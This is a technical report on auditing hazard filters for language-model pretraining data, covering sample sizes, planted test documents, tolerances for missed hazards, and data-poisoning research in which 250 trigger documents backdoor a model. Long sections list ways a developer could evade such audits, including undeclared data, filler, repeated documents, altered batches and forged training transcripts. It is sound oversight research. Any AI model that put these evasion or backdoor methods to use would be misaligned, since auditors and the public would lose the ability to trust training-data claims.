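Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't help. Even if the auditor knew that the error rate was exactly 0.1%, the number of false alarms would vary from sample to sample by about 17 in either direction, which is much larger than the signal of three. So someone has to reread the flagged documents. At 1.47 hours each, the time experts spent per item of the *SciHazard* benchmark, 279 documents would take about 410 hours.

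Dvořák, Bím and colleagues (2026), in *DEMUN*, describe a full-scale search of this kind for printed music in digitised books and newspapers that the Moravian Library in the Czech Republic doesn't catalogue as music. A small image classifier went through about four million pages and flagged 100,000. Four people checked these in under two weeks and found music on 1,507, or about one in 2,600 of all the pages searched. The classifier wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the pages without music, but more than 98% of the pages it flagged had none. The team estimates that adding a second, more accurate classifier would raise the share of flagged pages with music to 72%.

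The team had much more trouble measuring what the search missed. When they retrained the first classifier from a different random start, it missed 1% to 2% of the pages they already knew about. They treat this as a lower bound, because it leaves out pages that every version of the classifier would miss. Finding those would have required reading pages that the classifier had not flagged.

Reviewers who miss hazardous documents bias an audit in the developer's favour. If the auditor can show that reviewers catch at least a share s of the hazardous documents they read, dividing the upper limit on the filter's misses by s corrects for the reviewers' misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that this is valid if reviewers' errors are independent from one document to the next. With s = 80%, the upper limit rises from 14,600 to 18,300, and the lower limit on recall, treating the 495,000 removals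 as known, falls from 97.1% to 96.4%.

The correction doesn't work for the discarded set, where false alarms favor the developer by making the filter appear to have removed more hazards than it did. At an error rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 discarded documents would produce about ten false alarms in addition to the 124 true hits, so the auditor should have the flagged documents in this sample reread too.

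### The cost of machine reading

At one minute per document, one person would need 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to read a sample of 276,000. A language model could do the first reading for far less money. Documents in the corpus of O'Brien and colleagues average about 1,200 tokens, so with 2,000 tokens of criteria and examples attached to each, the sample comes to about 880 million tokens. Prices differ widely between models, but at $1 to $10 per million input tokens, the reading would cost between $880 and $8,800, plus a little for the model's short verdicts. The sample of 2.8 million documents for 99.9% recall would cost ten times as much, up to about $88,000.

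O'Brien and colleagues paid for all their pretraining runs under a $476,000 computing contract, and their models were tiny beside commercial ones. By comparison, the cost of machine reading is negligible for a large developer.

The difficulty then lies in the model's error rates. A reading model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents would send 2,760 of them to human experts, which is about two years of work at 1.47 hours each. A short human reading of the flagged documents could clear most of them first. Missed hazards are harder to deal with, since the model's s must be estimated from test documents that may not resemble the hazards in the corpus.

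### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A filter's misses may be spread unevenly across the corpus. If the filter requires two listed keywords, for example, a document with one seems more likely to be a miss than a document with none. The auditor could group documents by the filter scores in the committed records and sample the borderline group more heavily. This is called stratified sampling, and each group is a stratum.

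Suppose that 10 million of the 460 million retained documents scored close to the threshold, and that these include 4,500 of the 5,000 hazardous documents the filter missed. The auditor reads 20,000 documents from this borderline group and 20,000 from the other 450 million. The borderline sample would contain about nine hazardous documents, and the chance of finding at least one is above 99.9%. A plain random sample of 40,000 retained documents would have a 35% chance of including at least one.

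Sampling the borderline documents separately is much better for catching a leaky filter and learning what it misses, but much less useful for proving that a filter is good. To limit the total number of misses, the auditor multiplies the upper limit on the share of missed documents in each stratum by the stratum's size and adds the results. Nine hits among the borderline documents give a limit of about 8,500 misses there. The sample from the other 450 million documents had no hits, but that still allows up to 83,000 misses. The guaranteed recall is therefore only about 84%, again taking the 495,000 removals as known. A plain sample of 40,000 documents with no hits would have guaranteed 93%.

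The scores also come from the filter being audited. The home-brewing post about growing a bacterium would score as low as the soup recipe, because it contains no listed terms. The auditor would therefore sample least from the strata containing the documents the filter misses. Defining the strata with an independent classifier would help if that classifier misses different documents.

The developer also has to publish a separate root and document count for each stratum, or the auditor won't know how many documents each sampled one represents. A dishonest developer could still give its worst documents false low scores. The auditor can recompute the score of every opened document, but if the developer had moved 10,000 borderline documents into the large stratum, a sample of 20,000 from it would have only a 36% chance of including any of them.

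### Planting known hazardous documents

The auditor can avoid most of the reading by adding known hazardous documents to the raw corpus before the filter runs. If the filter removes all of them, its recall on such documents is probably high. With 99% recall, the chance that it removes all of 299 independent documents is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. If the filter removes all 299, the auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 99%. Showing 99.5% recall takes 598 documents, and showing 90% takes 29. To allow one miss and still certify 99%, the auditor needs 473 documents.

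These numbers are about a thousandth of the 276,000 documents in the random sample because every planted document is hazardous, while only about one in 92,000 randomly sampled documents is.

The commitment can make the test hard to cheat:

1. The developer publishes a hash of its filter, so that it can't tune the filter to the planted documents.
2. The auditor mixes the planted documents into a much larger delivery of ordinary text, spread over the developer's sources.
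3. The developer filters everything and publishes the roots of the retained corpus and the discarded set.
4. The auditor reveals which documents were planted.
5. The developer opens each one in the discarded set's tree. A planted document that it can't open there counts as a miss.
6. The developer deletes any planted documents that got through, and publishes a new root before training starts.

If steps 3 and 4 were reversed, the developer could move the survivors into the discarded set before committing. Without step 6, the audit would add hazardous text to the training data. Instead of planting the test documents, the auditor could run the committed filter on them privately, but that would not catch a bug that left a whole source unfiltered.

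The main weakness is that the result covers only documents like the planted ones. The test by O'Brien and colleagues was in effect a very large version of this design, with 9,782 hazardous papers and rewrites instead of 299. The size makes the 98% figure precise for that kind of text, but the figure doesn't measure how well the filter catches forum posts. The 9,782 items are also not fully independent, because they came from 2,444 papers, each with about three machine-written versions. A filter that recognises a paper's specialist terms will probably recognise them in a lecture based on it.

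Testing altered versions of known items can extend the coverage somewhat. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stress test in which the auditor takes known relevant items and makes several altered versions of each, using a method fixed in advance, such as paraphrase or spelling changes. An item counts as a failure if any version gets past the filter. If 300 items produce no failures, then at most 1.22% of items of that kind have a version that would get through, with 97.5% confidence. This bound covers only the alterations that the method produces.

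An auditor could generalise from planted documents to the whole corpus if they had the same mix of styles, languages and subjects as the real hazards. Nobody knows that mix, and the best evidence of it would be the hazardous documents that the filter missed and left in the retained corpus.

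## How many missed hazardous documents matter

The sample sizes in the previous section depend on how many missed documents the auditor wants to be able to detect. Reading 276,000 documents gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missed document if the filter missed 5,000, but the 5,000 was an assumption. An audit needs a tolerance, the largest number of missed documents a corpus can contain and still pass. Setting this tolerance requires some idea of what a model learns from those documents.

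### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested their 6.9-billion-parameter models on two versions of WMDP-Bio, because the original is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it. They made a harder multiple-choice test of 868 questions by dropping the 405 that three other language models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also built a completion test of 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores about 25% on either test.

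| Filter | Multiple choice | Completion | General knowledge (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier in both phases, threshold 0.0105 | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering lowered completion scores to about chance and had little effect on general knowledge. On the multiple-choice test, the filtered models stayed about ten points above chance. The models may have learned something from the missed documents, but they may also have learned tricks for multiple-choice tests. One attack, which altered the models' internal activations, worked well on the multiple-choice test but failed on the completion test, and O'Brien and colleagues speculate that it exploited such tricks.

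The paper doesn't report how many documents on the target subject the keyword list missed, but its labels allow a rough estimate. About 3.9 million of the documents that the list removed from the pretraining corpus were on that subject. If the list's recall on web pages was 98%, as on the test set, about 80,000 such documents stayed in. If it was 90%, about 430,000 did. Apparently, a model of this size can be trained on tens of thousands of on-target documents and still do no better than chance on the completion test. However, the labels were broad, so many of those documents may have contained little relevant to the test questions.

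The table would be more useful to an auditor if its filters differed more. It omits the extra-weak filter, which presumably missed the most documents.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 specialist papers. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens and 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. By comparison, 5,000 missed documents of average length hold about 6 million tokens, a fiftieth of the number used in the fine-tuning.

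This suggests that 5,000 scattered misses would teach a model of this size very little. But the comparison probably makes the filter look better than it is, because text may teach a model more during pretraining than in later fine-tuning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) notes this difference, citing earlier studies.

### Experiments with a known number of misses

Shilov and colleagues trained models of 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of simple stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the knowledge to keep out and controlled what share of the Spanish stories got past the filter. They measured the models' loss on Spanish text, which is high when a model predicts the text badly. The loss dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through, so the models were learning Spanish from the stories the filter missed.

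By the paper's figures, a filter that misses 1% of the Spanish lets through about 7 million tokens, close to the 6 million in the running example's 5,000 missed documents. But the missed Spanish made up 0.6% of the training text, more than 500 times the 0.001% share of the missed documents. How worried the developer should be therefore depends on whether the amount of hazardous text or its share of the corpus determines how much a model learns from it.

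In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. A model trained without the articles classified as biology still predicted biology text better than one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles, so it had evidently learned some biology from related subjects. A limit on missed documents doesn't limit this kind of learning, because articles that fall outside the criteria don't count as misses.

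Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, in models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Their classifier scores each document, and the developer chooses a cut-off for removal. A common choice is the cut-off that maximises F1, which weights precision and recall equally, but on their data it would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. They chose a stricter cut-off, which removed 99% of medical documents at a precision of 0.45, so more than half of what they removed was not medical.

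In the running example, missing 15% would leave 75,000 hazardous documents in the corpus instead of 5,000. A sample of about 18,400 documents would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 75,000, so an auditor could catch a developer who had accepted the F1 cut-off.

By one measure, a little fine-tuning undid even the harsher cut. After fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, or about 80 average documents, the 1.03-billion-parameter model predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. This need not contradict the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found, because the two teams measured different things. At three smaller model sizes, Glarou and Jaggi also tested the filtered models on medical questions once they had caught up on the papers, and the models were no better at predicting the correct answers than before the fine-tuning. A model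 can evidently pick up the style and vocabulary of a field long before it can answer questions about it, so a tolerance for missed documents based on loss would be much stricter than one based on usable knowledge.

The training method also affects how much a miss matters. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, steer what the model learns from labelled examples into that part, and set it to zero after training. When the unwanted subject was Spanish, what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish text mostly ended up in the reserved part too. In one run, 144 million tokens of missed Spanish taught the final model about as much as 965,000 tokens would teach a normally trained model. A developer that used this method could argue for tolerating more misses, but the auditor would have to confirm that the training run used it.

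### Poisoning with 250 documents

The best evidence on whether the number of documents or their share of the corpus matters comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts documents into the training data to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models, from 6 billion tokens up to 260 billion.

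Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The smallest model needed about as many, although it was trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text.

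In another experiment, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the training data. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger's effect.

Shilov and colleagues conclude from this work that larger models need increasingly accurate filters, because the number of malicious or mislabelled documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant regardless of its size. However, Souly and colleagues tested only malicious documents. The result plausibly extends to documents that a filter missed by accident, but that is an extrapolation.

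The figure of 250 can't be applied directly to missed hazardous documents, because planting a trigger is much simpler than teaching a subject. All 250 documents repeat one association between a phrase and a kind of output. The model can learn it without understanding anything, and ordinary text contains almost nothing that competes with it. In contrast, 5,000 missed biology documents might cover dozens of organisms and hundreds of techniques, with only a handful on any one step. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents to learn.

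Some hazardous knowledge might also take far fewer than 250 documents to learn. A model that has read millions of harmless biology pages already has most of the background, and one clear document might supply a missing step. These experiments don't quantify either possibility.

Missed documents would most resemble a poisoning attack if they all described the same procedure. A filter bug that skips one website could cause this. An auditor who finds several hazardous documents should therefore check whether they share a source or a subject, because 250 missed documents on one technique could matter more than 5,000 on unrelated techniques.

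### The sample needed for very small numbers

As a stress case, suppose the auditor did adopt 250 as the number of misses to detect. In a corpus of 460 million documents, that is one miss per 1.84 million documents. The table shows how many documents the auditor would have to draw for a 95% chance of including at least one miss.

| Hazardous documents in the corpus | Documents to draw | Share of the corpus |
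|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 276,000 | 0.06% |
| 250 | 5.5 million | 1.2% |
| 10 | 119 million | 26% |
| 1 | 437 million | 95% |

Machine reading of 5.5 million documents would cost roughly $18,000 to $176,000 at the prices assumed earlier, which a large developer could afford. Reviewing the flagged documents would be harder, because at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, reviewers would have to clear about 5,500 harmless documents to find three hazardous ones.

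Random sampling is a poor way to look for fewer than 250 missed documents. If only one was missed, an auditor has to read nearly the whole corpus to find it, and a developer who could do that reliably would have done better to filter the corpus with the same method.

Reading a random sample of documents is also a weak defence against actual poisoning. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used wouldn't meet any hazard criteria for biology, so a reviewer could open one and approve it.

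### A count, a share or a weighted total

A tolerance stated as a number of documents is the easiest to audit, because a random sample estimates that number. It also fits the poisoning results. If the number of documents matters and the size of the corpus doesn't, the permitted residual rate has to fall as corpora grow. Checking a tolerance of 5,000 misses in a corpus of 4.6 billion documents would take a sample of 2.8 million, ten times the sample in the running example. The drawback is that a one-paragraph forum post counts as much as a 300-page manual.

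A tolerance stated as a share of tokens accounts for document length, but it permits more hazardous text in a bigger corpus. At 0.001%, the 552 billion tokens of the running example could include 5.5 million hazardous ones, and a corpus ten times as large could include 55 million. The poisoning results suggest that a model trained on the larger corpus would learn more hazardous content, although both corpora met the same standard. A fixed limit on the total number of hazardous tokens would avoid this, and the developer should count a document once for each time that training uses it.

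None of these measures separates a detailed protocol from a page that mentions one in passing. A single protocol may well matter more than a thousand news reports about an outbreak. Strict criteria would exclude most of the news reports, but broad criteria, such as those of O'Brien and colleagues, could include many.

A severity-weighted tolerance gives each missed document a score and limits the total. The scale has to be steep, because if reviewers scored documents from 1 to 4, a protocol scored 4 would count only as much as four news reports scored 1. With scores of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, it would count as much as a thousand news reports.

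The weight given to a missed document should depend partly on how easily an attacker could get the same text elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well, as did the unfiltered one. A model's ignorance of a protocol therefore offers little protection against someone who already has a copy. That ignorance matters most for documents that are hard to find.

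Steep weights make the weighted total almost impossible to estimate from a random sample. Suppose the 5,000 missed documents consist of 4,990 of the lowest grade, with a weight of 1 each, and ten protocols of the highest, with a weight of 1,000 each. Their weighted total is 4,990 + 10,000 = 14,990. A sample of 276,000 has a 99.4% chance of containing none of the ten protocols. The auditor would then typically find three low-grade documents and estimate a total of 5,000, about a third of the true figure. If one protocol did turn up, it alone would push the estimate to about 1.7 million.

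A severity-weighted total best describes what the developer should care about, but a random sample can't check it. A workable compromise is to set one limit on the number of hazardous documents of any grade and a separate limit of zero for the highest grade. The auditor can check the first limit with the random sample. For the second, the auditor would search the whole corpus for highest-grade documents and test the filter with planted protocols, though these methods also have gaps. The developer should log both limits and the hazard criteria before the draw.

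### Evidence at frontier scale

These experiments are far smaller than the training runs that audits would cover. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3 × 10^22 computing operations for a full training run, roughly one three-thousandth of the Illinois law's 10^26 threshold. The largest poisoned model had 13 billion parameters, and the models in the other two studies had at most about a billion. All four studies also used harmless stand-ins.

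The limited evidence on scale suggests that a tolerance derived from small models would be too generous for large ones. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues offer as one reason extra clean text didn't dilute the poison. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning to catch up on medical papers, with the amount falling from 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters to 100,000 at 1.03 billion. That is a small drop over a ninefold range in size, and it is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

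A developer could do better than guess. To measure how much missed text their method leaked, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on the same clean data with increasing amounts of Spanish added, and recorded how well each one learned it. A developer could adapt this to set a tolerance:

1. Train small models on the filtered corpus with known numbers of target documents put back, for example 0, 500, 5,000 and 50,000.
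2. Test each model's usable knowledge of the subject, both before and after hostile fine-tuning.
3. Repeat this at several model sizes, and find the largest number of documents at each size that makes no measurable difference.
4. Extrapolate to the size of the real model, and set the tolerance well below the result.

The extrapolation is the weakest step, because the real model may be thousands of times larger than the test models and may be able to combine facts that they can't. The developer would also have to use a proxy subject or deliberately train models on hazardous text. Until someone publishes such curves for large models, a tolerance of 5,000 documents is a judgement, and the developer should state the experiments and safety margin behind it.

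## Why a committed corpus may not be the corpus trained on

Auditors decide how many missed hazardous documents to tolerate based on what the model might learn from them, but they can count only those in the tree. An inclusion proof shows that an opened document belongs to the fixed collection behind the published root, but the developer may never have trained on that document, and may have trained on others that it left out of the tree. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge in NoCherry that a sample shows the quality of the committed items, and that evidence of completeness has to come from elsewhere.

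Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a public trust that would license training data to developers. To enforce its licences, the trust would have to verify three claims:

1. The developer trained the model on the trust's data.
2. It used no other data.
3. The model it deploys is the one that the trust checked.

A published root settles none of these, however many documents the auditor opens.

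### Undeclared data

Suppose the hypothetical developer commits to 460 million clean documents but also trains on 50,000 hazardous ones that it never put in the tree. An auditor who opened all 460 million would find nothing hazardous and would correctly report that the committed corpus was clean. If the 50,000 documents were in the tree, a random sample of 27,600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, but because they are not, no sample of any size can include them.

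The 50,000 documents hold about 60 million tokens, or 0.011% of the training text. They could come from the discarded set, because listing a document as removed in the commitment doesn't stop the training program from reading it. This can happen by accident, for instance if an engineer points the program at a folder of unfiltered text.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that a developer can mix undeclared data into the declared batches (the groups of text the model processes in one step) or put it in extra batches between them. Chan and colleagues point out that the developer could also train on a private corpus first and then continue on the declared one. Every batch of the declared run would then contain only declared data. Starting from the parameters of an older model trained on unfiltered data would have the same effect, so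 the developer has to start from random parameters or declare the data used to train the starting ones.

Choi and colleagues developed tests for hidden training data, but these don't address small additions. They think any check that takes much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a difference of a few documents.

### Substitution and late commitments

A developer could also commit to one corpus and train on another. It might publish the root of the filtered corpus, find that the filtered model is worse at the biology its customers pay for, and go back to the unfiltered text without disclosing it. An honest developer could do this by accident if it reran its pipeline with newer text-extraction software and trained on the new output, while the published root was still for the old output.

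Leaving committed documents out of training can also make an audit misleading. Suppose the filter missed 5,000 hazardous documents and the developer trained on only a tenth of the corpus, including all 5,000. The share of hazardous documents in the training data would be ten times the residual rate the auditor measured. Choi and colleagues point out that omissions can also hide additions. A developer that drops 50,000 clean documents and inserts 50,000 hazardous ones of the same length trains on exactly the declared number of tokens.

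A developer that makes the root after training could first run a stricter filter over the text it had already used and commit only to the text that passed. The audit would then measure the recall of a filter that had no effect on the model. A transparency log shows when the root existed, but the auditor also needs evidence of when training began. That evidence is easier to get in *OVIG*, where a separate provider does the training and the model owner publishes the task before the provider starts. A developer that trains on its own machines can give a false start date.

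Some developers may still be collecting text when training begins. They would need to publish a new root for each addition before the model trains on it.

### Filler

Filler is harmless text that the developer puts in the tree but never uses in training. With f filler documents for every real one, the share of hazardous documents falls by a factor of 1 + f, and the auditor needs a sample 1 + f times as large to have the same chance of finding one.

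Suppose the developer adds 4.6 billion harmless web pages to its 460 million real documents. If the filter has missed 5,000 hazardous documents, the sample needed to detect at least one grows elevenfold, from 276,000 to about 3 million. If it has missed 50,000, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 10,000 falls from 66% to 9%. Hashing the added pages would take about 12 hours at the laptop speed that Karamuk and colleagues measured.

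Filler weakens an audit most when the tolerance is a share of the corpus. The 50,000 misses make up one in 9,200 of the real documents but only one in 101,000 of the padded tree, so a developer could meet a strict limit just by adding web pages. If the tolerance is a number of documents, filler doesn't make the corpus look cleaner, but it does require a larger sample. A clean sample of 276,000 from the padded tree would still be consistent with about 55,000 hazardous documents, so the auditor would have to sample more to show that there were no more than 5,000.

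Election auditors face the same dilution. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) describes a type of risk-limiting audit whose sample size is about seven divided by the "diluted margin", which is the margin of victory in votes divided by the number of ballot cards in the pile being sampled. In California's 2018 primary for governor, the last candidate to qualify led the next by 618,215 votes out of 7,060,646 ballots, or 8.76%, so a sample of about 80 ballots would have been enough if it contained no errors. If the pile had also held ten times as many cards from unrelated contests, the auditors would have needed about 880.

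A developer can also pad the discarded set, in this case with hazardous documents. If a filter removed 450,000 hazardous documents and missed 50,000, its recall is 90%. Adding 4.5 million hazardous documents to the discarded set before committing would raise the apparent recall to 99%. A language model could write them in bulk. The auditor can compare the sources in the opened records with the original pages, but pages disappear from the web, so a missing original doesn't prove that the developer invented the document.

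### Repeated documents

Even if the tree contains all the training data, the model may be trained on far more hazardous text than the tree contains, because documents can be repeated during training. Suppose the filter missed only five hazardous documents and the developer used each of them 1,000 times. The model would process 5,000 hazardous documents, counting repeats, but a sample of 276,000 documents from the tree would have only a 0.3% chance of including any of the five.

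It is hard to say how much the repeats would matter. Five documents cover much less than 5,000 different ones, but models tend to memorise text they see repeatedly, which would be a serious problem if one of the five were a detailed protocol. Repetition can also be accidental, since popular texts have many copies on the web and imperfect deduplication leaves some of them in.

The committed record can state how many times training will use each document, but the developer could record one use and then train on the document 1,000 times. Akgül and colleagues propose quotas for whole categories of data, but ruling out such overuse would take a quota for every document.

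### Changes between documents and batches

A training program converts documents into tokens and packs them into rows of fixed length, for example 2,048 tokens. With documents that average 1,200 tokens, a row might contain the end of one document, all of the next and the beginning of a third. The hash of that row matches no leaf in the tree, even if the developer has been honest.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) suggests that cryptographic checks may be limited to data with a single fixed form, such as metadata and timestamps, because they depend on exact wording.

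The developer can avoid most of this problem in a corpus audit by committing to the exact procedure that turns documents into rows: the tokenizer, the order of the documents, the separators between them, and the rule for cutting long ones. The auditor can then rebuild any row from the committed documents and compare it with what the model received.

Without such a comparison, it is easy to hide text in the conversion. The program could insert a paragraph into a document, or decode random-looking characters into a hazardous protocol just before training. In the second case, a reviewer who opened the committed document would see gibberish and might pass it.

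### Training after the main corpus

The hypothetical corpus of 460 million documents covers both pretraining phases, main and annealing, but a developer could commit only to the main phase and call that its pretraining corpus. This would leave out data somewhat richer in the target subject. The annealing phase was only about 9% of O'Brien and colleagues' training tokens, but their keyword list flagged a slightly larger share of its documents than of the main phase's. The annealing phase also comes last, and hazardous text near the end of training may have more lasting effects than the same text near the beginning, since clean text slowly weakened the planted trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

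Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses far less data, such as example answers written by people and their rankings of the model's answers. A developer could pass an audit of pretraining and then train further on undeclared text, as Chan and colleagues warn. The extra training could be small enough to escape notice. O'Brien and colleagues' hostile fine-tuning used about 0.06% as much text as the hypothetical corpus. Their filtered models resisted it, but a developer could train for much longer.

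In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. The developer can't commit to the training text in advance because the model hasn't written it yet, so Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply here. The developer could still commit to the tasks and the scoring program beforehand, and log the model's attempts as they occur. If the tasks involve searching the web, the log should include the pages the model reads, since the filter may have removed those same pages from the corpus.

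Text written by another model may reproduce hazardous knowledge that the developer's filter removed, if that model learned from an unfiltered corpus. Developers have a reason to use such text, because Chan and colleagues cite a finding that synthetic pretraining text can provide a significant portion of the benefit of human text. An auditor can sample it like any other text if the developer generates it in advance, filters it and puts it in the tree, but not if a program generates it during training.

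A developer may also train a new model to match an older model's probabilities for each next token, a method called distillation. The tree can include the text but leave out these probabilities, which carry some of the older model's knowledge. On harmless text they probably reveal little about pathogens, but the auditor can't check that by reading the documents. A developer that uses distillation should declare which model supplied the probabilities and what data that model was trained on.

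### Testing whether a record is complete

Financial auditors distinguish between checking that the items in a company's books are correct and checking that the books are complete. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items.

For example, suppose a company leaves a $1 million bill out of its list of debts at the end of December to look less indebted. The auditor could check every debt on the list and find each one correct. To find the missing bill, the auditor samples the company's January payments and checks whether the debts they settled were on the December list. Similarly, an auditor looking for unrecorded sales starts from shipping documents and traces them to the sales records.

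In elections, a separate compliance audit covers completeness. Philip Stark and David Wagner introduced evidence-based elections in 2012, in which officials must give the public convincing evidence that they found the true winner. Appel and Stark explain that drawing random ballots can't provide this evidence if the pile of ballots is unreliable. The compliance audit therefore has to establish that the pile contains every valid vote exactly once and no other votes, and that nobody has tampered with it. Among other things, officials check that the number of ballots sent to polling places equals the total cast, spoiled and unused, and they review the seals and custody logs.

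An auditor could do similar accounting for a training run by comparing the number of tokens the model processed with the total in the committed records. This would expose a developer that padded its tree with ten times as much filler as real data. But the 50,000 undeclared documents would raise the processed total by only one part in 9,200, or not at all if the developer dropped clean documents to make room for them.

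A test for undeclared data has to start from the text the model received and trace it back to the tree. The auditor draws documents at random from the training batches, and the developer has to supply an inclusion proof for each. The 50,000 undeclared documents would then be as likely to be drawn as declared ones. Software can check the proofs without anyone reading the documents, so the auditor could check every document in the batches. The table shows what this test would find if the auditor had an accurate record of the batches.

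| Difference between the tree and the training data | Would tracing batches back to the tree find it? |
|---|---|
| Undeclared documents | Yes |
| A different corpus substituted | Yes, wherever the two corpora differ |
| Hazardous documents left out of a late root | Yes |
| Filler | No, the auditor has to check that training used the committed documents |
| Repeated documents | Only if the software counts the uses of each document |
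| Text altered on the way to the model | Only if the software rebuilds the batches from the documents |
| Data from later stages | Only if the record covers those stages |

The main difficulty is knowing whether the batch record is accurate. A financial auditor can check January's payments against the bank's own records, and election officials can count paper ballots without relying on the voting machines. Appel and Stark compare relying on a voting system's own electronic records to "asking a defendant whether the defendant is guilty". A record of training batches normally comes from the developer's own software, so a developer that hides documents from the tree can hide them from that record too. Xu and colleagues propose a ledger that lists the documents used in each training step, but they acknowledge that checking it doesn't verify that the training happened as recorded.

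## Tying the committed corpus to the training run

Since 2023, several research groups have looked for ways to test a developer's record of its training batches using a small fraction of the compute needed to repeat the training run. Each method supplements the published root and requires the auditor to trust something new.

### Deriving the data order from the corpus

Choi and colleagues made an early attempt to tie a corpus to a training run in 2023. In their protocol, the developer gives the auditor a transcript of the run, which contains the data, the training code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters saved during training). The auditor tests the transcript for signs of forgery.

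A developer with a finished model could try to forge a transcript backwards. It would pick a harmless corpus, then choose initial parameters that already lie close to the finished ones, or arrange the documents in an order that pushes the model towards them. Choi and colleagues take both choices away from the developer:

1. The developer hashes all the documents, then hashes the result together with a 32-bit number that it chooses. This final hash is the seed.
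2. A public random number generator turns the seed into the model's initial parameters.
3. Another generator turns the seed into the order in which training uses the documents. The last documents in this order stay out of training, and the auditor later uses them for comparison.

Choi and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree for the hashing, so the seed that sets the document order could be the hash of the corpus root and the chosen number. Changing one character in one document changes the root and produces an unrelated order. This exposes a root made after training, because the order derived from it would not match the order used in training.

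The chosen number lets an honest developer run several experiments on one corpus, but a dishonest one could search about four billion orders for one that puts particular documents near the end of training, where they may have more lasting effects. Setting the order with a beacon value published after the commitment would remove this freedom. ZkAudit, a system for proving facts about a private training run, uses a public source of random bits to set the order (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*).

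The method also assumes that nobody can find a second corpus and seed that lead to the same model. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this holds because large neural networks end up with very different parameters depending on where they start. The argument fails for the simplest models, which reach the same solution from any starting point.

### Testing what the model remembers

To check the order of the training data, the auditor relies on the fact that a model briefly predicts text it has just seen better than other text. Choi and colleagues measure this effect as the model's average loss on held-out documents minus its loss on a given document. In their runs, the average difference for each stretch of training data peaked at the checkpoint saved right after that stretch.

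The auditor samples documents that the transcript assigns to one stretch of training and measures how much better the model predicts each one after that stretch than before it. If the transcript's order is false, about half of these documents should, by chance, improve by more than the median document in the corpus. If the order is true, clearly more than half should.

In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on a public collection of web pages for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, about 8.8 billion tokens in all. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. The auditor's tests covered 1% of the documents. For each sampled document, the auditor calculates about four losses, including those for the comparison documents, and one loss takes roughly a third of the compute of a training update. The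 tests therefore take 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%, of the compute used in training.

The tests are good at finding declared documents that the developer never used. Choi and colleagues secretly left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's documents, and could use their measure to tell honest segments from those missing only 5%. An auditor could use the same approach to detect filler. If the developer had padded its tree with ten times as much harmless text as it trained on, about 91% of the committed documents would have left no trace in the model.

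Undeclared documents are much harder to find, because the auditor has never seen them and so can't test whether the model remembers them. Choi and colleagues look for segments in which the parameters moved unusually far, retrain the model on the declared data for those segments, and compare the results. In experiments, they added 50% more web text, or 5% of computer code from GitHub, to a single segment. Retraining revealed both additions, but repeating one of 18 segments takes 5.6% of the run's compute, more than four times as much as all the memory tests.

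The smaller addition was about 25 million tokens, or 5% of its segment. The hypothetical developer trains on 552 billion tokens, so if it also used 18 segments, 50,000 undeclared documents would make up only about 0.2% of one segment. Choi and colleagues concede that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added within a few segments, and that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. A developer might also hide a jump in the parameters by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves them.

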